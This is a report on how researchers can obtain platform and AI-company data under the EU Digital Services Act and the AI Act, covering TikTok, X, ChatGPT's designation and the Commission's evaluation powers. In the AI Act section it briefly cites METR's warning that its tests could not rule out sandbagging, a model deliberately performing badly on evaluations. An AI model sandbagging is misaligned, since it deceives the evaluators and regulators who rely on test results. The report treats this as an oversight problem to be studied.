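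For this, the applicants requested both public and internal material from TikTok. The public material, such as posts under certain hashtags or from certain accounts, was hard to collect because TikTok's research API did not work properly. The internal material included records of how people reshared videos outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its community standards. The request for guidelines could have tested whether "data" in Article 40 covers documents as well as databases but, judging by the reasons the applicants list, the regulator did not reach that question.

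They filed the application with the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025. The Irish regulator, which decides on TikTok, refused it on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The team had failed five of the seven conditions:

- They had not proved that they qualified as researchers at a research organisation.
- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
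- They had not sufficiently justified the data and the time frames.
- They had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the data protection concerns.

The two conditions missing from this list are disclosure of funding and a research purpose tied to systemic risk, so the regulator seems to have accepted paid political content around an election as a proper subject. The application failed because its paperwork and level of proof were inadequate.

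The first failure was avoidable. All three worked at universities, but they sent proof in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts. The other four failures are harder to dismiss as clerical errors. The team had used security and data management practices that had satisfied research funders before, but the regulator wanted more.

Goanta and Iamnitchi also applied before most of the guidance existed. Coimisiún na Meán published its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) in December, after they had applied. The regulator's fuller guidance followed in February; MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported it on the 20th, a day after the refusal. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame for applying too soon, though they had also wanted to test the procedure.

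Their main conclusion is that researchers should treat Article 40 as a legal procedure, not as a grant application. A grant application is mostly a conversation among academics, whereas Article 40 applicants ask a public authority for a decision that someone may later challenge in court. Irish law governed the whole procedure, although the researchers had applied in the Netherlands and assumed that Dutch administrative law would cover them. The Dutch coordinator's opinion was not binding. The Irish statute, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), treats an application forwarded by another country's coordinator as an application to the Irish regulator.

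The regulator is probably strict partly because a very rich company may take it to court if it approves a weak application, whereas a research team refused on a sound one loses a few months and can apply again. Any authority in that position would lean towards refusal, at least until a court has ruled on how much proof is enough. The law firm Matheson, whose clients include companies that would receive these requests, expects case law to develop quickly once the requests begin. It also lists reasons the task is hard for everyone: more parties than usual, difficult judgements about confidentiality and systemic risk, several other laws to apply, and a duty to keep supervising the researchers after they get the data.

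Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as the university's own, with one researcher representing it. It needs the data protection officer, the security and data management staff, and the lawyers from the first day. If two universities apply together, they must also agree on common security standards and who would be liable for a leak. In the Irish survey, 79% of respondents had access to a data protection officer or similar and 74% to legal services, so most universities have these staff, but getting them to spend weeks on an untested procedure is harder.

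Researchers disagree about whether others should apply now. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that a poorly prepared application wastes a place in a long queue, and advise colleagues to wait until they are ready. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, in an essay on the regime's hopes and limits, argue that researchers should not wait for others to go first, because coordinators need strong cases to win the first disputes with platforms. Both pieces of advice are sound, but researchers can't copy a successful application until someone has written one.

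### The fine on X

No platform has yet had to answer a reasoned request, so the evidence on how platforms treat researchers comes from applications for access to public data. Platforms judge these applications themselves under Article 40(12), and the Commission has begun to punish bad practice.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The fine was for misleading users with paid blue check marks, keeping a defective advertisement archive, and obstructing researchers. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) put the part for obstructing researchers at €40 million, a third of the total.

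The reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy. They said they had obtained it under subpoena, and presented it as proof of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling reply that the dispute concerned posts already visible on X, and that X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

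The duty applied to X from 28 August 2023. For more than two months X had no application process for researchers. They could pay for the commercial API or write to an email address that X had not publicised, as Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, recounts. X then introduced a form, but approved nobody before 26 January 2024. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. (Fabbri gives a rejection rate of 95.8%, which does not quite match, but both figures mean that about one applicant in twenty succeeded.)

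X told the Commission that three employees, all part-time, assessed applications. Some applicants waited more than a month for a reply, while X gave them two weeks to answer its own questions. X would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed.

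Marsh and Seiling use an invented case to show how X's objections worked together. A US researcher studying covert influence campaigns wants posts about elections in several countries, some in the EU. X would first have rejected the researcher for being outside the EU. It would then have objected that the project examined how bad actors used X rather than X's own systems. Finally, it would have said that the project was not exclusively about risks in the EU. The Commission rejected all three arguments. Article 40(12) does not require researchers to be in the EU, the use of a platform matters as well as its design, and a study can look beyond the EU if that helps explain risks inside it. The Commission also accepted a wide range of disciplines and methods, both qualitative and quantitative.

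Three further points in the decision concern only public data. A platform cannot charge for this access in a way that restricts research, require applicants to belong to an institution, or use its terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping (collecting public pages with automated software). The broad reading of systemic risk should matter for vetted access too, because both routes use the same term. A coordinator could presumably depart from that reading, but would have to explain why.

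X contested nearly everything. According to the headings of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X's main defences were that it had reasonably balanced access against its own legitimate interests when the Commission had issued no delegated act or guidance, that it had answered applicants swiftly, and that it had good reasons to forbid indiscriminate scraping. The complaint about guidance is partly fair, since researchers had also criticised the Commission for saying so little. But a lack of guidance does not excuse X for having no application process, and the delegated act concerns vetted access, a different route that X repeatedly confused with this one. The Commission agreed with X on one point, the length of time for which X granted access.

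X also complained that tight limits on seeing and quoting the Commission's evidence kept it from defending itself properly. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) expected this dispute to reach the EU courts and expected other companies to make the same complaint.

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 90 working days from the decision, until mid-April 2026, to produce a plan for fixing researcher access. X had to stop using its narrow eligibility rules, provide free access to its API without undue delay, let researchers ask for larger quotas, and drop the contractual ban on scraping.

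The Commission fined X more than two years after X's duty began, a long delay for a researcher who wanted to study one election. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected. The Commission has also opened several proceedings over public data and accepted commitments from AliExpress, the Chinese marketplace. Under the DSA, a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding instead of ruling that the company broke the law. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing vetted access, and says it will watch the platforms closely.

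Other platforms treated researchers better than X did. Klinger and colleagues collected the acceptance rates that TikTok and YouTube disclosed under an EU code of conduct on disinformation, as well as waiting times reported by researchers. The table also includes the figure for X from the Commission's decision.

| Platform | Accepted applications for public data | Average wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|
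| X | 4.7% (May 2024) | 69 days (17 applications) |
| TikTok | 34% (second half of 2024), 76% (first half of 2025) | 32 days (13 applications) |
| YouTube | 33% (second half of 2024), 61% (first half of 2025) | 13 days (3 applications) |

The figures on waiting times come from very few volunteers, and an approval does not guarantee useful data. Of the 27 researchers in the Irish survey who had used a platform's own access programme, two received all the data they requested, sixteen received part of it, and nine received none of it. Even so, TikTok's acceptance rate more than doubled in half a year, and YouTube's nearly doubled. Either the platforms had become more willing to grant access, or applicants had learned what to write, or both.

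### Researchers in the German courts

A researcher whom a platform turns away can go to court without waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group in Berlin, took X to court twice. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) give the claimants' account in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. One of the three works for the group, and the other two work for the organisation that supported its lawsuits.

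In the first case, begun in 2024, the group wanted public posts about elections in Germany. It asked for an urgent order and lost because it had waited too long to sue. It had spent that time corresponding with X. German courts usually expect such a claim within a month or two, since a claimant who waits longer does not seem to need an urgent order.

For its next project, on the 2026 Hungarian elections, the group set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused to provide data. Berlin's regional court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Claimants normally have to sue a company in the country where it is established, which for X is Ireland, where litigation is expensive and losing can cost a great deal. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court overturned that decision. It treated X's refusal as a tort, a civil wrong for which a claimant can sue outside the company's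 home country, and ordered X to give the group access to its API until 30 June, with no quota.

The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals could count as researchers, that the group was an activist organisation with political aims, and that the group's data protection measures were too weak. More importantly, it held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without the Commission. Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, though they often do.

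The victory does little to help researchers applying for vetted access. A coordinator, rather than a platform, decides their applications, so a refused applicant's dispute is with the Irish regulator and would probably have to go through the Irish system that the Berlin claimants were trying to avoid.

The case also shows why so many researchers in the Irish survey feared repercussions. X's lawyers told the court that the research was a way to interfere unduly in elections. Around the same time, the House Judiciary Committee published documents that named European disinformation researchers, including some connected with the group. The United States has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA.

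### What practice may fix and what it won't

Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, predicted much of this before any coordinator had made a decision. The European Research Council, which funds science for the EU, had supported an 18-month pilot that brought researchers together with the Commission and the national coordinators. The researchers also attended a roundtable with large platforms. They expected the first requests to move slowly because the parties would misunderstand each other. Researchers think about methods and academic freedom, while regulators and data protection officers worry about liability and may impose unnecessary restrictions.

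Such problems should become less common now that the guidance Goanta and Iamnitchi lacked exists and GESIS advises applicants. Coordinators also now hold rounds of questions, which should bring language mistakes to light. Some countries have barely begun. AKOS, the Slovenian coordinator, scheduled an event for 2 December 2026 to introduce researchers to DSA data access, according to Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*. Knowing the procedure does not guarantee approval, however. Two members of the refused TikTok team knew it about as well as any outsider could, having taken part in the European Research Council pilot, but the team still failed five conditions.

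Other problems come from the rules, which leave Ireland's coordinator to decide on applications involving most large platforms. It will therefore remain the bottleneck however well the other coordinators perform. Klinger and colleagues call the coordinators relatively well resourced, whereas Goanta and Iamnitchi see serious limits on what they can handle. More staff in Dublin would help with the volume of applications, but most vetted access in Europe would still depend on how cautious the Irish coordinator chooses to be.

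Researchers must also file a separate application for each service. A team that wants to compare how five platforms handled the same election must file five applications and specify and justify the data it needs in each. To reduce this work, Pierri and colleagues propose sorting datasets into levels of sensitivity, with a standard agreement and safeguards for each level. This seems the most useful of their proposals, because applicants would know in advance how much security a regulator expects, and the regulator could approve routine requests without working out new terms each time.

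Funding poses a circular problem, because funders want to know that a project will have its data before they pay for it, and few researchers can afford months of paperwork without a grant. Klinger and colleagues say that applicants must already have secured their funding. That may overstate the rule, since the delegated act has applicants state whether the money has already been awarded, which implies that a pending grant is acceptable. Even if it is, the funding problem remains, as Pierri and colleagues find no planned EU support for the research.

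In September, Weller still found the data catalogues superficial. The platforms still write them, but pressure from the Commission could improve them. Experience with the form will not settle the dispute Annabell describes over the meaning of "data", so a court or the Commission will have to.

The largest unknown is still how the platforms will behave. They promised to cooperate at the May roundtable, but while the EU was working out the rules, they had argued that their data were too sensitive to hand over and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Researchers have leaked or mishandled data before, and Klinger and colleagues admit that storage in their field was often sloppy. But as Weller pointed out, the platforms regularly sell such data.

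In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, several platforms were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was to return to the arrangement of Meta's 2020 election study, in which researchers propose hypotheses and the company tests them. A later independent analysis found that study seriously flawed because the published research did not disclose that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election. This omission made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. Some platforms also hinted at legal action against researchers. The first reasoned requests will therefore probably meet resistance, and nobody can yet say whether the coordinators will insist on them.

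Pierri and colleagues also wanted the EU to close what they called a regulatory blind spot. They argued that large language models such as ChatGPT meet all the criteria of the DSA because they are intermediary services, have millions of users in the EU, and can create systemic risks, for example by influencing elections. The models are also built into services that the DSA already covered, as Grok is on X. In August 2026 the Commission closed part of the gap by adding ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

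## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act: what researchers could ask OpenAI for

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's heaviest duties, which include Article 40, so researchers will be able to seek internal data from OpenAI by the same procedure as from TikTok or Google. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán will decide on their applications because ChatGPT's main EU establishment, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is in Dublin. How much data researchers can get depends partly on exactly what the Commission designated, and lawyers disagree about that.

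### What the Commission decided

OpenAI has four months from the notification of the decision to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) wrongly put it at the end of November, which is only three months, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, wrongly put it at the end of December. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, submit to independent audits and open its data to vetted researchers. A breach can cost up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

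OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's web search feature, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission used this number without endorsing how OpenAI calculated it. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. Both figures count only people who use search, so ChatGPT's full EU audience is larger.

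The harder question was whether ChatGPT is a search engine. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines one as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format". According to PPC Land, the Commission published one paragraph of reasoning, in which it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, pointed out two days later that the Commission had not published the decision itself. Most of the argument over the decision's scope therefore relies on a press release.

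### Does it cover the whole assistant?

Those who had urged the Commission to act wanted it to assess ChatGPT by what it does, whatever its form. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the DSA is a law about risk, and that it should cover a service that reads and summarises web pages even if the service returns a paragraph instead of links. The Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to determining who counted as the provider in its decision against X.

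In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further. They consider ChatGPT plainly a search engine when web search is switched on, and they cite a recital of the EU AI Act that describes such chatbots as a possible form of search engine. They would apply the same label with search switched off, because a model trained on much of the internet also answers open questions from stored knowledge. That second claim is a stretch, because the DSA counts people as users of a search engine when they see indexed information, and Lorente and Gardhouse themselves call this wording "potentially problematic" for a chatbot without web access. They also regard part of ChatGPT as an online platform, because users can publish custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files) for others to find.

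The main objection to applying the DSA to ChatGPT is that the law governs companies that carry other people's content. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that a chatbot is not a hosting service, because the model writes the text and the user only requests it. In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University raises a similar concern about search engines, which is that the law assumes an intermediary that stays neutral towards the content, while a chatbot that composes its own answers may be doing something closer to editing. Mast agrees that some of the rules fit badly but finds it defensible to classify ChatGPT as a search engine, because the definition leaves the format open and many people use ChatGPT to search.

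Calling ChatGPT a platform might also have helped OpenAI. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* explains that platforms have a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users upload. The label could have implied that ChatGPT's answers were third-party material that OpenAI merely hosts.

However, the search label may limit how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. The Next Web, relaying a report by Politico, describes a designation that leaves most conversations uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses which of them to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the DSA, complained that emotional dependency and manipulative design fall outside the law's strongest obligations.

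Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the designation more broadly. They write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that Article 34(1) requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which they think could include the chat function. Even if it doesn't, they argue, the risk assessment should examine how the model is designed and used, from its training data to the ranking of its output, because this shapes the information users receive. They also compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, but this seems to favour the narrow reading, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

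Bassini notes that the Commission designated "simply" ChatGPT, although the user figure came from ChatGPT search, and leaves the question of scope open. According to PPC Land, the Commission can still investigate the functions behind a designated service and, where applicable, any related system.

The related-systems argument looks like the best one for researchers. ChatGPT can turn search on and off automatically several times in one conversation, but a model writes the answers throughout, so nobody could properly assess the search feature's risks without studying that model's behaviour. This does not bring everything about the model into scope. Mast suggests a sensible division in which the AI Act deals with model-level risks and the DSA deals with the service built on the model, as people use it. On that view, researchers have a good claim to data on how a model behaves inside ChatGPT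 and a much weaker one to data on the model in general. Both conclusions are inferences from the text, and the Commission or a court could reject them.

### Five things researchers might request

Article 40(4) does not restrict requests by which feature of a service produced the data, but an applicant must connect the data to a systemic risk that arises from the designated service.

If the coordinator accepts the connection and sends a reasoned request, OpenAI can seek an amendment only on the two usual grounds, that it lacks access to the data or that providing them would pose a significant risk to security or confidential information. The argument that the data are unrelated to a search engine fits neither ground, so OpenAI would probably have to make it in an Irish court.

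The table applies these tests to five kinds of data. All entries are inferences from the DSA and the delegated act, since no coordinator or court is known to have ruled on a request to OpenAI.

| Data | Listed systemic risk | Link to the designated service | OpenAI's likely ground for amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Depends on the project: elections, minors, mental well-being and others | Strong where ChatGPT searched the web, disputed elsewhere | Confidentiality; no access to deleted chats |
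| Refusal rates on self-harm prompts | Minors; physical and mental well-being | Good if chat is a related system | No access, if OpenAI never compiled them; security of its safeguards |
| Results of tests before a release | Depends on what OpenAI tested | Strong for a ChatGPT feature, weaker for a model on its own | Trade secrets |
| Biological-risk evaluation | Public security; public health | Weak, unless tied to ChatGPT's safeguards | Confidentiality; security; no access to material that outside testers hold |
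| DSA risk assessment | All of them | Certain | Confidentiality of particular passages |

Researchers could ask for **conversation logs**. Recital 13 of the delegated act lists data on what individual users saw and how they reacted, and logs are the nearest equivalent in a chatbot. They would show what people really ask ChatGPT and the answers they get, which no outside test can reproduce. They are also far more intimate than most social media data, because people discuss their health, politics and relationships with a chatbot believing that nobody else is reading. A coordinator would presumably require a small sample with names removed, in a secure processing environment, and the researchers would need a strong justification under EU privacy law. Some logs will be gone, since OpenAI keeps temporary chats for only 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse.

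The dispute over scope matters most here because, if the Act covers only ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI could offer just the exchanges in which ChatGPT consulted the web. Those exchanges alone would be of little use to anyone studying how a conversation about an election or a diet develops. Lorente and Gardhouse say ChatGPT consults the web for 46% of queries, but the article they cite appears from its title to be about company culture, so the figure needs a better source.

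Researchers could ask for **refusal rates on self-harm prompts**. The subject clearly falls within the DSA, which names both minors and mental well-being, and refusals are one of OpenAI's measures to reduce the risk. The link to search is less obvious, because ChatGPT may answer a person in distress without searching the web. The request would therefore test whether the chat function counts as a related system.

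OpenAI might reply that it has no such rate. To calculate it, someone would have to decide which prompts concern self-harm and which answers are refusals, and Meta has already argued that platforms should not have to create data they do not hold. Researchers could avoid this objection by requesting the underlying records and calculating the rate themselves. OpenAI might also say that detailed results would show people how to get around its safeguards, which is a reasonable concern about individual prompts but a poor reason to withhold monthly totals.

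A coordinator may ask why the researchers can't send the prompts themselves. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe sent election questions to ChatGPT and Gemini during the 2026 Hungarian campaign and found that they often gave unreliable and inconsistent guidance, as MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reports. Such a study shows how a chatbot responds to scripted prompts, but only OpenAI can know how ChatGPT responds to real teenagers after an hour of conversation.

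**Tests before a release.** Recital 13 names tests of new features before deployment, so this request has the clearest support in the text. OpenAI should also accumulate more of these results over time. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the company must assess risks every year and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on them, which could happen often with a product that changes so quickly. Mast adds that chatbot developers, unlike operators of ordinary search engines, already study their services through laboratory-style experiments.

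How far the right of access extends depends on what was tested. If OpenAI tried a new memory feature on a group of users, the results concern ChatGPT. If it tested a model months before deciding which products would use it, the company can argue that the results concern a component rather than ChatGPT itself. In either case, OpenAI would probably object that sharing the results would reveal trade secrets.

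**A biological-risk evaluation** is the item closest to the dangerous capability assessments that companies summarise in their system cards. The risk fits the DSA's list, which includes public security and public health. Lorente and Gardhouse place help with designing biological threats under public security.

The weak point of such a request is its connection to the service. Developers sometimes run these tests on a version of the model without the usual safeguards, as Anthropic did for several of its biology scores, and OpenAI could say that ChatGPT users never use that version. But Article 40 also covers research into whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and it is hard to judge a safeguard without knowing what the model could do if the safeguard failed. A cautious coordinator might still reject the request on the ground that biological weapons fall under the AI Act, whose guidance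 singles them out.

The grounds for amendment also fit this case awkwardly, because they protect the service and confidential information but do not cover danger to the public. To request an amendment over a transcript that contained a workable step towards a pathogen, OpenAI would have to describe it as confidential or argue that it exposed a weakness in the safeguards. The coordinator could address the danger through the access terms, for example by letting researchers read transcripts on a secure system with the hazardous steps removed. If an outside body such as SecureBio wrote the test and kept the answers, OpenAI could truthfully say it does not have them.

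Even a successful request would set a limited precedent, because the DSA's data-access duties depend on the size of a service's EU audience. A company with an equally capable model but 10 million European users would not have to give researchers any data under Article 40. Mast expects other chatbots with comparable search functions to be designated once they pass the user threshold. A chatbot inside an already designated service may not need its own designation. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion for ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

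**The DSA risk assessment.** OpenAI must write this document because of the designation, so its link to the service is beyond dispute. Article 42 also requires the company to publish a report of the results after its audit, but it can remove confidential passages. Researchers would want the full text and, even more, the supporting documents. OpenAI must keep these for at least three years under Article 34(3), so it would have difficulty claiming that they no longer exist.

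It is unsettled whether an internal document counts as "data". Under the delegated act, a platform's data catalogue should cover the risks identified in its own assessments, which helps researchers a little. Those risk assessments may also be the most promising way to reach the other test results. If OpenAI relies on a self-harm or biological evaluation to tell the Commission that a risk is under control, it can hardly claim the evaluation is unrelated to the designated service. OpenAI could avoid this by not citing such tests, but the Commission might then ask why it left them out.

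### No catalogue and no known application

The easier route, which covers public data, offers researchers less at ChatGPT than at a social network, because only one user sees most of what the chatbot produces. Its public data consists mainly of custom GPTs and perhaps conversations that users have shared by link, and a narrow reading of the designation might exclude both. The dispute that researchers won against X in Berlin concerned public posts, which have no real equivalent on ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to study ChatGPT conversations will therefore depend on vetted access or on volunteers who donate their chats.

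OpenAI has not visibly prepared for applicants. In late November 2026, its DSA compliance page had contact points for authorities and users, a form for reporting illegal content and the latest user figure, but no data catalogue or instructions for researchers. No catalogue is known to exist elsewhere. The duty begins only in January 2027, so the company is not late.

No application for OpenAI's data is publicly known either, though the portal would not show a pending one. The closest case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using vetted access to investigate whether these summaries take readers away from news sites. No coordinator had approved an application by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch had presumably applied for the data but not yet received them. The Irish coordinator's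 decision on that application could be an early sign of how it treats answers written by a model.

Many applications never reach a decision. Germany's coordinator received eight by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land. A team that applies for ChatGPT data in the first week of January 2027 could wait until about the end of April for the Irish coordinator's answer, even without an extension.

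## The EU AI Act: access for appointed experts, no route for researchers who apply

A biological-risk evaluation is hard to obtain through the DSA because it concerns a model, while the DSA regulates services. The EU regulates models through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. "Systemic risk" is narrower here than in the DSA and means large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons. The Commission can read a company's records on these risks, test the model and appoint experts to help. But the Act has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40, so researchers who want the same evidence cannot apply to a public authority for it.

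### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can start by requiring documents under Article 91. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, these include technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other compliance records. A company that ignores the request, or sends incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine.

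If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may do so to check that the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. Officials could use that conversation to ask why the company chose a particular danger threshold, which published summaries often don't explain.

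Article 92 mentions access only through APIs and other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission request the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, whereas under the DSA the platform may be the one that keeps such logs.

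The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had supported the broad access powers in the draft. Uuk (2026), its head of European policy, cited METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. METR had warned that its tests could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. An official with the same limited access would have the same problem.

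The Commission may not have enough staff to make full use of its enforcement powers. When those powers began on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice had called for an AI safety unit of 100. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Outside experts could therefore help a lot, and the Act provides for them.

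### Experts by appointment

Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of the people it selects, or it can buy the work under the EU's procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They give opinions on general-purpose models, including their systemic risks, classification and testing (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). Members serve for two years (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). They must be independent of AI providers, and the panel's founding rules, published on EUR-Lex, provide for paying them for tasks that the AI Office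 requests. The panel's warnings can prompt the AI Office to start an evaluation, but Article 92 does not give members a general right to read companies' files.

Suppose virologists at a Dutch university doubt a company's claim that its model gives no meaningful help with known viruses. If the DSA's procedure applied, they would choose the question, specify the data and submit an application. The coordinator would have to approve them if they met the seven conditions, and give reasons if it refused.

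Under the AI Act, the virologists could answer a call for expressions of interest and might win a place on the Commission's list. They would then have to wait for the Commission, which decides whether to evaluate that model, what to investigate and whom to use. If it picked them, they could see far more than most vetted researchers will, possibly including the weights. However, they would be answering the Commission's question, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation's rules on experts give them a right to publish the answer.

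The two laws also let companies object to different things. Under the DSA, a platform can contest the data sought in a reasoned request but not the researcher's qualifications. Under the AI Act, an AI company can send the Commission its concerns about an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the company "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The rules on access do not let the company file an amendment request to offer less or different data, though it could presumably go to court.

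To judge an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk thought the draft version of this test was too weak. It left out research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards, and the European Medicines Agency looks back three years for comparable ties. Yet Uuk also proposed letting people straight from AI companies serve until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. A scheme for vetted researchers would draw partly on the same small pool, and the DSA's strict condition on commercial interests might exclude many people in it.

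### The Code of Practice

A Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out the detailed duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, whose drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its duties. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

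The AI Office receives the fullest account. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally send the office a Model Report with no redactions except those that national security law requires. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, gives all the evaluation results that matter for understanding them, and describes the tests, the scoring and the elicitation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the office might at first receive only five transcripts from a test with 200 questions about a virus. The company must add any others that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the office can ask for a larger sample.

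Signatories must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary needs to include only "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards. Signatories do not have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

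External evaluators, who test a model by agreement with its developer, see something in between. The Code requires signatories to use them before releasing a model, but again exempts models similar to a safe one. It also exempts companies that search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. These companies must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators must receive adequate access, time and information, and the information can include past evaluation results where these suit the risk and the method. The company chooses the evaluators and is the first to judge what is adequate.

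The first draft of the Code came slightly closer to letting outsiders check a company's documentation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the draft envisaged testing by independent experts, who might also review suitable parts of the company's own evidence. However, this review was optional, and the experts were not researchers with their own projects.

The Code's nearest equivalent to an application route starts after a model's release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought (its written reasoning) and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for judging applications. The virologists could apply under this rule and try to get the model to help with a virus. They would not get the company's own protocol, transcripts or internal report, because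 the duty does not cover records of how the company tested the model.

Under this route, a signatory must not retaliate against evaluators who follow a short list of conditions. Its disclosure policy also cannot let it delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The DSA's delegated act sets no such limit on non-disclosure agreements. But the company decides which researchers get access, as X did when it rejected most applicants for public data.

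The AI Office is working on a kind of accreditation for external evaluators. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would rate evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from the company's managerial, financial and operational influence. It covers evaluators engaged by companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) expressly excludes the scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint. Accreditation could make it harder for a company to choose a weak or friendly evaluator. However, a high score would not give an evaluator a right to any data, whereas a coordinator that vets a researcher under the DSA also orders the platform to provide the data.

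### How much access is "appropriate"?

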